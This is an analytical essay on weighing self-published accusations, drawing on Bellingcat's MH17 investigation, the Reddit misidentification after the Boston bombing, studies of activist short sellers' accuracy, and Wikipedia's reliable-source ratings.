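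The judges did not take any of this on Bellingcat's word. Their spoken account of the evidence mentions neither Bellingcat nor the 53rd Brigade, so they did not rely there on the match that took up much of the 2014 report. They had intercepted phone calls, and phone mast records that followed the same route as the pictures. The mast records corroborate Bellingcat's work better than the pictures do, because the judges and the volunteers were looking at many of the same images. The judges also had missile fragments and an account from a separatist fighter who saw the launch. Lawyers for Pulatov, the only defendant to contest the case, argued that a 5.7-gram fragment from a crew member's body was too light to be one of the bow-tie-shaped pieces unique to a newer Buk warhead. Nobody could have settled that from social media, but in a test explosion, pieces that started at 8.1 grams had ended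 up as light as 2.5.

The court could not establish who gave the order to fire, or why, though it concluded that the crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. Claims about people and decisions have generally been less well confirmed than claims about the vehicle. Bellingcat (2017) argued that Russia's decision to supply a Buk fitted its wider escalation of the war. Ukrinform's *MH17 crash* describes a later Bellingcat report on the soldiers who drove the convoys. JIT's *MH17 Rapport* (2023) states that investigators halted the inquiry because they had too little evidence to charge new suspects. They reported strong indications, but not conclusive evidence, that President Putin had approved the supply of the weapon.

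Two international rulings followed in 2025. In May the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken international air law. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing and, according to a short online summary, *Flight mh17*, for the further suffering its denials and obstruction caused the relatives. Because the judges held Russia answerable for the separatists as well as its own soldiers, they did not need to decide exactly who fired the missile. The rulings therefore strongly support the claim that Russia was responsible, but give much weaker support to any claim about a particular brigade or driver.

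### Russia's objections and the critics'

Russia denied any involvement (Euronews, 2022) and called the Dutch verdict "politically motivated" (DutchNews.nl, 2022). Its most detailed alternative account came from Almaz-Antey, the state-owned maker of the Buk, which placed the launch near the village of Zaroshchenske. Kyiv Post's *Journalist investigation MH17 downed by Russia-brought Buk surface-to-air missile* gives Bellingcat's reply that separatists seemed to control that area too.

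The judges at the District Court of The Hague treated Almaz-Antey much as a careful reader should treat an activist. They accepted that the company knew the weapon better than almost anyone. They also noted that it was under sanctions over MH17, and that the Russian authorities behind it had repeatedly presented forged or doctored material. They held that this did not make the company's findings worthless, and asked for calculations that others could reproduce. They rejected the findings because independent experts agreed that the methods weren't transparent. Pulatov's lawyers also submitted reports from an American agency, but the judges found that these mostly repeated Almaz-Antey's conclusions without further support. In the terms of the first section, the American reports had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

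Some of the accused suggested outside court that the evidence was fabricated. The judges answered that nobody could have forged so many different kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. The evidence counted because it was varied and had passed tests. Quantity alone would have been a poor guide, since fake accounts posted 111,000 tweets about MH17 in three days, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *Prosecutor's reply May 16-17-18 May 2022* (2022).

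Other critics attacked Bellingcat's conduct. A hostile blog post, *Bellingcat disrupts MH17 trial* (van Houcke, 2021), accused it of ridiculing defence lawyers and discrediting witnesses, and asked whether intelligence services were using it to steer the trial. If the accusation of ridicule is fair, it is a reason to discount Bellingcat's opinions of the defence, but not physical evidence such as the white markings on the launcher. *Anatomy of US/Dutch Duplicity on MH17* (van de Beek, 2022) raises a more substantial objection, that the original American satellite imagery never reached the prosecutor or the court. Outsiders can't check a secret image, so they should give it little weight. But the judges had other evidence for the launch site, including smoke-trail photographs from two towns and satellite images of the field from before and after the crash.

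Official investigators can also slip into advocacy. In *The MH17-judgment* (2023), the Dutch lawyers van Oosten and Moerdijk describe the judges' anger at the prosecutors for putting case documents on a public website before the verdict. The selection was one-sided, because the website left out the defence's arguments about some of those documents. The judges rebuked the prosecutors and weighed the evidence separately.

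### How Reddit users accused the wrong people

The Boston bombs went off near the marathon's finish line on 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Reddit users soon created the forum r/findbostonbombers and searched crowd photographs for men with backpacks, since the bombers had probably carried the devices in bags.

But spectators carry bags too. If 1,000 people near the finish line had a backpack, including both bombers, each of them would have had only a 2 in 1,000 chance of being a bomber. Users added details such as a heavy-looking bag or a man looking away from the race, but they never worked out how many innocent spectators fitted those descriptions. On 18 April the *New York Post* ran the front-page headline "Bag Men" with a photo of two young men whose picture had been circulating online but who had nothing to do with the bombing.

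That evening the FBI released pictures of its two real suspects. Some users thought that one of them resembled Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Early the next morning, a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had named Tripathi over their radio. A television cameraman, a BuzzFeed reporter and a large account associated with the hacker collective Anonymous spread the claim. The journalist Alexis Madrigal later traced the rumour for *The Atlantic* and found no mention of the name in recordings of the police radio.

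It looked to Reddit users as if the police had confirmed their guess. But there was no police report, and the tweet may well have come from the same online speculation. Like the bloggers who reposted the river-town dossier, the cameraman and the reporter added no new evidence. Within hours, officials identified the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi's family had already received so much abuse that they took down the page they were using to look for him. A rowing crew found his body in a river in Providence on 23 April.

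Speed alone doesn't explain the Reddit users' mistake, because Bellingcat was also fast. Its first post giving the location of the launcher is dated 17 July, the day of the crash, and anybody with a map could test it. The Reddit users were accusing a man of murder, and they skipped the steps that might have stopped them. Nobody established that Tripathi was in Boston on the day, or found the recording of the police radio before passing on the claim. Nor did anyone compare the FBI's picture with pictures of other young men to see how many matched it as well as Tripathi did, as Bellingcat did with its launchers.

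Reddit already had a rule against posting personal information. Its general manager, Erik Martin, apologised publicly a week after the bombing and admitted the company had been wrong to hope the search wouldn't turn into a witch hunt.

### What the Berkeley Protocol requires

The closest thing to a shared standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is mainly for people investigating human rights abuses and international crimes, whose findings may end up in court, so few campaigners would meet all its requirements. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that reporters need their own protocol for open-source intelligence (OSINT).

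Investigators should preserve online material early because it can disappear. They should record at least a page's address, its underlying code and a dated capture of the whole page. Best practice is to also record a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. They should then keep one copy untouched and work on another.

Provenance means where an item first came from. The protocol recommends the phrase "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or sent it privately. Bellingcat was similarly careful with its photograph from Torez. The earliest copy it could find was posted at 8:09 p.m. on the day of the crash, but it suspected that a local page had posted the picture earlier and then deleted it.

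Verification has three parts. Investigators look at the source, including its history, funding and connections to the parties. They examine the file for signs of editing, and they compare the content with facts they can establish separately, such as the weather, the landscape or the length of a shadow. The protocol warns about circular reporting and about the mistakes untrained people make when they identify someone from physical features, as happened in Boston.

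Investigators must also keep several working hypotheses open without favouring one. The protocol suggests that they decide what would count as exonerating information when they draw up search terms. Reports should include material that helps the accused and should explain any gaps. By this standard, the river-town dossier in the first section should have printed the manager's letter to the council.

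Finally, investigators record their method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. They correct their errors, or report them to people who can limit the harm, and they avoid emotive language and overstatement. Bellingcat would probably have had to remove the word "undeniable" to follow the rule against overstatement.

### What a model can check on the page

Some of this leaves traces in a published document. A model that receives only text can check more of these traces than one might expect, though authors can fake most of them.

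| Feature on the page | What a text-only model can check | How an author could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Original files or archived copies | Whether the links exist and, if the model can browse, whether the linked text matches the claim | Link to pages that don't support the claim, or archive a forgery |
| Working shown for places and times | Whether the times, distances and directions fit together | Build a consistent story around a false location |
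| Earliest known copy | Whether the author gives one, and whether other sources lead back to it | Plant the item through another account first |
| Rival explanations | Whether they include the accused party's own, and whether the evidence separates them | Choose a feeble rival and defeat it |
| Stated confidence and gaps | Whether the title and summary go further than the body | Add cautious phrases throughout |
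| Corrections | Whether they carry dates and affect the main claims | Correct only trivial mistakes |
| Record of the method | Whether another person could repeat the steps | Describe searches that nobody made |

Some of these features should persuade a reader much more than others. Cautious wording takes almost no effort, so on its own it is weak evidence that the author was careful. A link to a record that somebody else holds is much harder to fake, at least if the reader follows it. A hash is easy to overrate, because it can show that a file hasn't changed since the author saved it, but not that the photograph in the file is genuine.

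A model working from text alone is best at checking consistency. The text of Bellingcat's report contains all the awkward tweet times, and it shows that the summary is more confident than the body. But the evidence for the launcher's identification is in overlaid photographs, where Bellingcat says the positions of the markings clearly match. If a training pipeline or search tool has removed the photographs, the model has only Bellingcat's description of the match. It can report that Bellingcat matched the vehicles and look for someone who checked, such as the JIT, but it can't honestly count the match as something it has verified.

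A model that can see images could examine the overlay, but image generators can now easily make convincing fakes, so a set of mutually consistent pictures is weaker evidence than it was in 2014. Records held by third parties, such as phone-mast data or a permit office's files, have lost less of their value as evidence.

A claim can still be true when a feature is missing. The judges in the MH17 case used two smoke-trail photographs from the internet even though investigators never identified the photographer. The landscape showed that the camera was in a block of flats in Snizhne. The line from there to the smoke and the line from another photographer's balcony in Torez crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi.

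## Short sellers' reports: how often accusers with money at stake are right

Activist short sellers have self-published hundreds of accusations, and later events have tested many of them. These are better evidence of how often self-published accusations are right than two cases, such as Bellingcat's correct finding about a missile launcher and Reddit users' mistake about a missing student. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. An activist short seller then publishes an investigation arguing that the company is overvalued or fraudulent. Many post their reports on their own websites or on Seeking Alpha, a site for investors' articles, and state that they will profit if the price falls.

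The main studies measure short sellers' accuracy indirectly, through outcomes such as share prices, corrected accounts and penalties, rather than marking each claim true or false. The apparent success rate depends heavily on which outcome is used.

### What happened to the accused companies

Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 American campaigns from 2006 to 2011. The short sellers were small investors who couldn't wait for the market to agree with them, because a short position is expensive and risky to hold. They published their research for free to persuade existing shareholders to sell. Prices fell, shareholders sold, and views of the companies' official filings rose sharply, which suggests that many readers checked the records. But a fall in price measures only what investors believe, which the campaigns were meant to change.

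In *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (2021), Brendel and Ryans followed the companies for longer. They collected 351 reports on US-listed companies that 25 repeat short sellers published between 1996 and 2018. Of these, 54% alleged securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, later took accounting enforcement action against 6% of the targets. Another 25% were delisted (their shares left the stock exchange), 18% were acquired, and 51% had no severe outcome. Separately, 15% restated their accounts.

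None of these figures measures how often short sellers are right. A company can be delisted because its business is failing, without any fraud, and the SEC weighs the cost of each investigation, so it doesn't pursue some real frauds. Brendel and Ryans also compared the targets with similar companies that short sellers hadn't attacked. Those companies faced almost no enforcement actions, and 64% of the actions against targets addressed issues the short seller had raised, so the enforcement figure is decent evidence that short sellers find real problems. But between 1% and 2% of the comparison companies were delisted each month, against 1% to 3% of the targets, so many of the targets' delistings would probably have happened anyway.

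Han and Lopez-Lira (2022), in *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports*, found that claims of overvaluation had no predictive power, while reports that stressed fraud predicted larger cuts in companies' investment and share issuance. A more recent study of 820 reports found that short sellers were informed and skilled, according to The Irish Times' *Short sellers ridicule fund managers’ vanishing attention spans* (2025). Much of their work was reading public filings that other professionals had overlooked, so readers can often check the same documents.

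Companies responded to only 31% of the reports that Brendel and Ryans collected. Their data show how little some of those replies revealed:

| Company's response | SEC accounting action | Delisted | Acquired | No severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3% | 26% | 22% | 49% |
| Further information | 2% | 30% | 23% | 44% |
| Lawsuit, filed or threatened | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Investigation by outside lawyers | 29% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
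| No response | 7% | 24% | 15% | 55% |

Companies that denied the accusations lost their listings about as often as those that stayed silent. Announcing an investigation was a much worse sign, though only 14 companies did so. Three said the investigation had cleared them, six disclosed wrongdoing, and the other five never released the findings and were later delisted.

Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers* counts 24 suits after 1,100 reports, with data up to August 2025. In every case, the company's shares failed to recover against the S&P 500. Grizzly is a short seller, so it has an interest in making lawsuits look like a sign of guilt. A company whose shares have collapsed also has more reason to sue, whether or not the accusation was true.

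### Pseudonyms and price reversals

Some authors may need the price to fall for only a few days. In a "short and distort" scheme, the author spreads a false story and profits from the sell-off before the price recovers. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies from 2010 to 2017. He found that share prices fell and then rebounded sharply, estimated the mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, and concluded that the authors were probably trading options to exploit it.

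The reversals were large relative to the falls, but both were small. In an earlier version of the paper, Mitts (2018) matched the pseudonymous articles with real-name articles about similar companies. After adjusting for market movements, shares attacked under a pseudonym were down about 1.06% two days after publication and 0.73% three trading days later. Shares did better in the days after publication than around it in about 55% of pseudonymous cases, compared with 50% of real-name cases. That difference could matter across a whole market, but it is very weak evidence about any single article.

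Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, published a fierce reply, *Distorting the Shorts* (2022). He reports that only 359 of the 1,720 articles in Mitts's data came with a declared short position, and that those companies' share prices showed no significant reversal. He attributes the overall pattern to articles published near companies' earnings announcements, when prices and options trading are often volatile anyway. He also says Mitts consults for companies that short sellers have targeted.

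Block and Mitts both have an interest in the answer, but Mitts's data are public, so anyone can check the count of 359. Mitts responded that some authors could be lying about their positions, which is possible but hard to test. Block also accuses Mitts of fraud, but a dispute over how to define a short seller doesn't establish fraud.

Research on openly declared fraud campaigns is more favourable to short sellers. *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a study by Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas in which the target's share price fell and rebounded within five days in a third of campaigns. Over longer periods, those targets' shares did no better than other targets' shares, so a quick rebound is poor evidence that a report was false. General Electric's shares fell 11% in a day in 2019 when the analyst Harry Markopolos accused it of accounting fraud,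 then recovered after the company's rebuttal. Brendel and Ryans note that the company later paid $200 million to settle SEC findings related to issues in his report.

An author's record under a lasting name, real or invented, is probably more useful to a reader than whether the author is anonymous. Brendel and Ryans found no evidence that the outcomes of 56 reports by anonymous authors differed from those of other reports. But they included only short sellers who had published more than one report, so even the anonymous authors had a reputation to protect. Mitts argues that manipulators abandon a pseudonym once the market stops trusting it and start again under another.

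In 2018, an anonymous online post questioned the solvency of Farmland Partners, a property company. The post prompted Mitts to get involved with companies directly, and he approached Farmland, according to The Japan Times (2022). Three years after the post appeared, its author retracted important claims while settling the company's lawsuit. The retraction is evidence against the post, but weaker evidence than a voluntary correction, because a company can also sue over an accurate report and force an author who can't afford a trial to withdraw it.

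### Hindenburg on Nikola

Hindenburg Research was an American short seller that published under its own name and that of its founder, Nathan Anderson, until he closed it in 2025. In September 2020, General Motors announced that it would take a stake in Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks. Two days later, Hindenburg declared a short position in Nikola and called the company "an intricate fraud".

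Hindenburg's best-known claim was about a promotional video in which a Nikola truck appeared to drive along a desert road. Hindenburg said that Nikola had towed the truck to the top of a slope and let it roll. As evidence, it published text messages from a former employee, located the road in Utah and let a car roll down it in neutral. Nikola first called the report a "hit job", then said it had never claimed the truck was moving under its own power. Nikola had effectively conceded how it made the video and disputed only whether the video had deceived anyone.

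Nikola's founder and chairman, Trevor Milton, resigned within two weeks of the short seller's report. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $125 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. In 2022 a jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud for false statements to investors about Nikola's products and technology, and acquitted him on another securities fraud count. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Milton denied wrongdoing and appealed. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, which removed his punishment but was not a ruling on the evidence.

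The claim about the video held up, and the jury's verdict supports the claim that Milton misled investors. No court decided that the whole business was a fraud. Nikola delivered a few hundred trucks before it filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, and the bankruptcy doesn't show whether the business was a fraud, since honest vehicle start-ups fail too.

### Hindenburg on Adani

In January 2023 Hindenburg Research accused the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate with businesses in ports and energy, of "brazen stock manipulation" and accounting fraud. Its report ended with 88 questions for the group. Adani's listed companies lost more than $100 billion in market value in little over a week. The group denied the accusations in a 413-page reply and said its companies' disclosures had already covered 65 of the questions. Hindenburg said the reply had failed to answer 62.

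India's market regulator, SEBI, has since rejected central parts of the report. The report accused Adani companies of hiding loans to each other by passing the money through outside firms. The payments were real, but in September 2025 SEBI rejected the inference that they were fraudulent. It found that the borrowers had repaid the loans with interest, and that the rules at the time didn't treat the transactions as dealings between related parties. SEBI has also dismissed the allegations of stock manipulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SEBI Presses Ahead Against Hindenburg, Others In Adani Case* (2026).

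A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court reported in 2023 that SEBI had been unable to establish who ultimately owned 13 offshore investors in Adani shares. If nobody has identified the owners since, that part of Hindenburg's case remains unproven rather than disproven.

Business Standard's *Mkts regulator presses ahead against Hindenburg, others in Adani case* (2026) reports that SEBI has begun hearing arguments in its case against Hindenburg. SEBI is trying to recover gains from trades allegedly made with advance knowledge of Hindenburg's report. A ruling against Hindenburg would be evidence about how it and its associates traded, but would reveal little about who owned the offshore investors.

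Hindenburg's accusations are easy to confuse with a separate American case. In 2024 prosecutors charged the group's chairman, Gautam Adani, with misleading investors about an alleged $250 million bribery scheme to win solar energy contracts, which Hindenburg had not alleged. The Justice Department later moved to drop the case. Its reasons included that the alleged conduct was centred in India, according to Nair (2026), *US DoJ says Adani investors suffered no losses*. Adani denied that his offer to invest $10 billion in the United States had influenced the decision, according to Law360's *Adani Denies $10B Offer Led To DOJ Dropping Case*.

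A judge permanently dismissed the criminal charges against Adani in August 2026 without a trial, as Malik (2026) reports in *US Court Dismisses Adani Criminal Case; Gautam Adani Says 'Truth Prevailed'*. The judge criticised the Justice Department's "highly unusual" move to drop the charges, according to Law360's *Judge Lets Feds Drop Adani Fraud Counts But Rebukes DOJ*. The SEC had brought a parallel civil suit, and Rediff's *Adanis win US court hearing* (2026) reported in April that a judge had agreed to hear Adani's arguments for dismissing it.

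Neither the indictment nor its dismissal showed whether Hindenburg's report on Adani was right. A search on that question could easily retrieve either event, because the names and the word "fraud" match, and a model might then count it as a verdict on the report.

### Turning a track record into a prior

When a repeat short seller accuses another US-listed company of accounting fraud, data from Brendel and Ryans suggest that the SEC confirms such accusations at most about 7% of the time. Of the 351 reports in the data, 6%, or about 21, were followed by enforcement actions, and 64% of those actions, or about 13, addressed something in the short seller's report. About 190 reports alleged fraud, so even if all 13 actions followed reports in that group, the SEC confirmed only 13 in 190.

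The probability that an accusation is true should be higher than that, because the SEC doesn't act on every fraud. If it acts on one true accusation in three, then:

probability that the accusation is true = 7% ÷ 1/3 = 21%

That puts the prior odds at roughly 1 to 4. The assumption that the SEC acts on one in three true accusations is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The prior would be 14% if the SEC acts on half of them and 35% if it acts on a fifth.

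This prior already accounts for a short seller having made an accusation and offered the usual evidence. A reader who raises the probability again because the report exists or looks detailed counts the same evidence twice. Only evidence that most such reports lack should change the probability much.

Suppose the company then hires outside lawyers to investigate. About 4 of the 21 companies that later faced enforcement had done this (19%), compared with 10 of the other 330 (3%). The likelihood ratio is about 6, though this is very rough because it is based on only four companies. A ratio of 6 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, or 60%. That is plausible, since 6 of the 14 investigations (43%) disclosed wrongdoing, and the share would be 79% if the five unpublished ones had also found it.

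Short sellers' track record is distorted partly because they look for weak targets. A standard formula for spotting manipulated earnings flagged 28% of the companies they attacked, compared with 16% of companies generally. Other investors were already betting heavily against many of the targets. Some of the short sellers' apparent accuracy therefore comes from choosing suspicious companies, before investigating anything. Requiring authors to have published more than once may also have excluded people who gave up after a bad first report.

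Regulators may also act because of the report. Brendel and Ryans couldn't tell whether the SEC had followed the short sellers' leads or noticed the same warning signs. If SEC investigators start from a report but then obtain the company's own records, their findings can still corroborate it independently. The greater problem is that the similar, unaccused companies used for comparison may have committed frauds that nobody looked for.

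These figures don't apply directly to activists. A short seller can search thousands of companies for the most suspicious one, while the woman in the river town is suing the plant she happens to live near. The prior for her accusation should come from comparable plants and campaigners, and the 21% from American accounting disputes is at best a rough reference point.

### Whether a declared stake should lower trust

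A short position gives the author a reason to exaggerate, but an author who holds it long enough also loses money on a mistake. Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas found that heavier short selling before a campaign alleging fraud predicted worse results for the target. A year later, heavily shorted targets had returned 25 percentage points less than lightly shorted ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. They were also more likely to restate their accounts or be delisted. But the researchers measured all short selling in the shares, so these results partly reflect what other investors knew, not only the size of the author's bet.

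A short seller's stake gives them much less reason to be accurate if they can close the position right after publishing. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left, a prominent short seller who published under his own name, of 13 counts related to securities fraud and acquitted him on four. Prosecutors argued that he had secretly traded against his public statements soon after making them. Their case didn't depend on his reports being false, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*. The conviction is a good reason to distrust a short seller's price targets or promises to hold a position, but not to reject a company filing that the short seller quotes.

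A publisher that declares its own position may still not reveal who else is paying for the accusation. Troutman Pepper (2024) describes an SEC settlement in which the investment adviser Anson agreed to pay $2.25 million over payments to a publisher of short reports. The SEC said that Anson had concealed the payments through intermediaries and recorded them as research services. Anson neither admitted nor denied the findings.

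As with the river-town dossier, the author's interest matters most for claims that rest on the author's word. American courts have drawn a similar line in shareholder lawsuits. In Fortune (2025), lawyers from Paul Hastings describe an appeals court's decision about the quantum computing company IonQ. The court held that shareholders had not shown that a short seller's report revealed the truth about the company, because the report's non-public information came from anonymous sources and its author disclaimed the accuracy of the opinions in it. The lawyers were advising companies that face such reports, so they too had an interest. The decision is about what shareholders must show to bring a case, so a report that fails that test may still be right.

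## Wikipedia's rules for self-published and partisan sources

Researchers could score short sellers against later penalties and corrected accounts. Most campaign groups have no comparable record, so Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who regularly decide whether to cite them, rely on written rules and public argument. Their decisions also affect AI systems. Wikipedia made up about 3% of the weighted training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). Renée DiResta argues in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that whoever controls which sources count as reliable on Wikipedia controls what machines, and then people, learn about the world. A 3% share is large for one website, though too small to amount to control.

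### When editors may cite a self-published source

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to cite a reliable, published source that directly supports any claim likely to be challenged. Self-published work normally doesn't qualify, but the policy makes an exception for established experts writing in their own field if independent publishers have already published their work on the subject. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy also lets editors cite what people self-publish about themselves, as long as it isn't unduly self-serving and doesn't make claims about others.

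The expert exception doesn't cover claims about other living people. A respected toxicologist's blog might be an acceptable source on how a chemical affects the liver, but not for an accusation against a plant manager. Editors are also supposed to remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people immediately, without waiting for discussion.

Under these rules, editors could not use the river-town dossier to report that the plant's managers hid the breaches. They might be able to cite the permit office's records for the 24 breaches, if the office had marked them as breaches. Comparing raw readings with a limit from another document could count as original research, which Wikipedia bans. Some true and well-documented findings therefore stay out of Wikipedia until a newspaper or another independent publisher reports them. That makes sense for an encyclopedia whose anonymous editors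 can't vouch for their own investigations, but it would be a poor rule for anyone trying to find out what happened.

Editors disagree about which advocacy reports are self-published. In *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025), a formal request for comment, they considered several definitions. Under the narrowest, a work is self-published only if nobody could have stopped its author from publishing it. That covers the woman's dossier but not a report from a large human rights charity. Under the broadest, nearly everything that doesn't come from a traditional publisher, such as a newspaper or an academic journal, is self-published. Editors could then never cite the charity's report for a claim about a living person.

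One editor complained that colleagues "invariably" treat an organisation as not self-published when enough of them find it useful for such claims. Others thought the argument distracted from whether a source checks its facts and has a reputation for accuracy. Groups like the Midas Project, which co-published *The OpenAI Files*, are the hard cases because a colleague who may be able to stop a bad report also wants the campaign to succeed.

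### How the source list works

Since 2018, Wikipedia editors have kept a list of the sources they argue about most often. Anyone can raise a source on a public noticeboard. If the question is important or heated, an editor opens a request for comment, which typically runs for about a month. An editor who took no part in the discussion then judges the consensus, giving more weight to good arguments than to the number of votes, and someone adds a summary to the list.

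*Reliable sources/Perennial sources* describes the list as an information page rather than a policy, and warns that context matters "tremendously". It also notes that a source may be missing only because it hasn't come up often enough. An unlisted source therefore corresponds to an F in the Admiralty system (reliability cannot be judged) rather than an E (unreliable).

| Rating | What it means for editors | Example |
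|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts in its field | Amnesty International |
| No consensus | They decide case by case | *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it about living people | The Canary, a left-wing British site |
| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | *The Sun* |
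| Blacklisted | Wikipedia's software blocks new links to it unless an editor grants an exception | Change.org |

Blacklisting is mainly a response to abuse, although the five ratings look like grades of truthfulness. Editors blacklisted Change.org because they worried about people using Wikipedia to gather signatures for petitions. A program that treated the blacklist as a list of the least truthful sources would misinterpret that entry.

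A source doesn't have to be neutral for Wikipedia's editors to rate it reliable. They consider Amnesty International, which campaigns for human rights, generally reliable for facts, though they may choose more neutral wording than Amnesty's, according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Editors deal with bias mainly by attributing claims in the text, which they expect for opinions and contested labels. An attributed claim can still be left out, because editors must also give each view "due weight", or space in proportion to its coverage in reliable sources.

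The entry for *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, comes closest to separating a document's layers as the first section did. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors may cautiously use the newspaper for non-political events in mainland China, but they should separate the facts from the paper's view of them. They also shouldn't treat a detail as false because *China Daily* left it out, which is a sensible rule for omissions by any partisan source.

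### Bellingcat

Wikipedia editors held a request for comment in 2019 on Bellingcat, the group that traced the MH17 missile launcher. According to the perennial sources list, the consensus is that Bellingcat is generally reliable for news, preferably with attribution, though some editors consider it biased.

The Dutch verdict on MH17 supports the good rating, but some of Bellingcat's findings, such as its match between photographs of the launcher, depend on its own judgment. With attribution, which takes only a few words, readers know whose judgment it is. As of June 2025, the latest discussion in the entry dated from 2021, the year before the verdict, so the rating doesn't reflect the best test of Bellingcat's early work.

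### The Southern Poverty Law Center

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) is an American civil rights organisation that tracks extremist groups and publishes a list of hate groups. After a request for comment in 2025, Wikipedia editors rated it generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States, according to the site's perennial sources list. They also call it a biased and opinionated advocacy group. They attribute its views to the SPLC, especially when it labels an organisation a hate group, and they don't automatically put that label in the opening of the organisation's article.

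Critics object most strongly to the label. *CRC in the News*, a page from the conservative Capital Research Center, includes the argument that the SPLC's list contains genuine neo-Nazis but has recently added mainstream Christian and conservative groups. Wikipedia's rule partly accommodates this objection, since editors treat the label as the SPLC's opinion. But attribution doesn't fully solve the problem, because if hundreds of articles repeat that the SPLC considers a group hateful, readers may remember the accusation and forget who made it.

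On 21 April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC, accusing it of defrauding donors by secretly paying more than $3 million to informants associated with violent extremist groups (Wang, 2026, *Southern Poverty Law Center Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges*). *SPLC was suspected of more crimes than current charges show* (Crozier, 2026) reported that the SPLC still faced charges in November and that the Justice Department had reviewed allegations that went far beyond them. Allegations that prosecutors considered but didn't bring should have little effect on a reader's view of the SPLC.

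The Daily Wire, a conservative site, complained that Wikipedia's editors had kept the SPLC's good rating and placed the indictment 65 paragraphs into its article. The Daily Wire has a stake in this because editors rate it generally unreliable, but anyone can check the article's edit history to see where the indictment appeared. The claim that editors were protecting the SPLC is an inference about their motives.

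The indictment is about what the SPLC told its donors and others, not whether it described extremist groups accurately, so it's weak evidence against the rating. It could matter more for particular claims, such as those about Unite the Right, the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. According to The Daily Wire, editors removed details of payments to an organiser of the rally. If a court finds that the SPLC made such payments, articles that cite it on the rally should tell readers about them.

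### The Anti-Defamation League

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has three ratings on the perennial sources list. Editors consider it generally reliable on most subjects, including American extremism. They judge it case by case on antisemitism that doesn't involve Israel or Zionism, and rate it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism connected with the conflict. They trust the ADL's database of hate symbols on whether a symbol exists, but not on its history.

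About 120 editors argued for two months in 2024 before reaching this result. Some defended the ADL in every context, and others wanted to reject it altogether. Critics objected that the ADL had begun counting pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and relied on a definition of antisemitism they considered too broad.

The ADL called the downgrade part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, warned that it would be a real problem for American Jews if journalists began ignoring the ADL's data. His concern about the consequences is serious, but it isn't evidence that the ADL's statements were accurate.

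The entry for the conflict gives two reasons for the low rating: the ADL acts as a pro-Israeli advocacy group, and it has repeatedly published false and misleading statements without retracting them. Under Wikipedia's rules, only the false statements should count against its reliability, since Amnesty is an advocacy group too. The rating therefore depends on evidence that the ADL gets facts about the conflict wrong unusually often, which a collection of bad examples can't establish. It would be better to check a random sample of the ADL's statements and the same number from other groups that campaign on the conflict.

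### Do the ratings reflect editors' politics?

Many conservatives think so. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, complained in a piece reproduced by Capital Research Center that Wikipedia approves the SPLC while heavily restricting sources such as Fox News, the *New York Post* and The Daily Wire. A similar complaint came from Britain in 2017, when Wikipedia's editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* and an editorial in *The Times* suggested that they disliked the paper's opinions more than its inaccuracy.

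Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its main critics, has argued that editors should treat *The Epoch Times* as reliable, according to DiResta. Editors deprecated the newspaper in 2019. In nine proposals published in 2025, Sanger also called for Wikipedia to abolish source blacklists, allow competing articles on the same subject and reveal who its most powerful editors are. Competing articles would let readers see what each side thinks the other left out, but readers would have to work out for themselves which to believe.

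In August 2025 two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised efforts to bias Wikipedia's articles. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, for records, including information about editors. The foundation has said that it doesn't intervene in the community's decisions about sources. The discussions are public, so critics can read the arguments behind a rating without knowing the editors' names, though they might miss an interest that a name would reveal.

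Defenders of the list can point to left-wing sites with poor ratings, including AlterNet, CounterPunch and The Canary. They can also point to Check Your Fact, a fact-checking site that editors rate generally reliable even though they deprecated its owner, the conservative Daily Caller. These examples show that editors don't rate sources by party alone, but they can't rule out a smaller bias. A count of left-wing and right-wing sites can't rule it out either, because one side may publish more falsehoods than the other.

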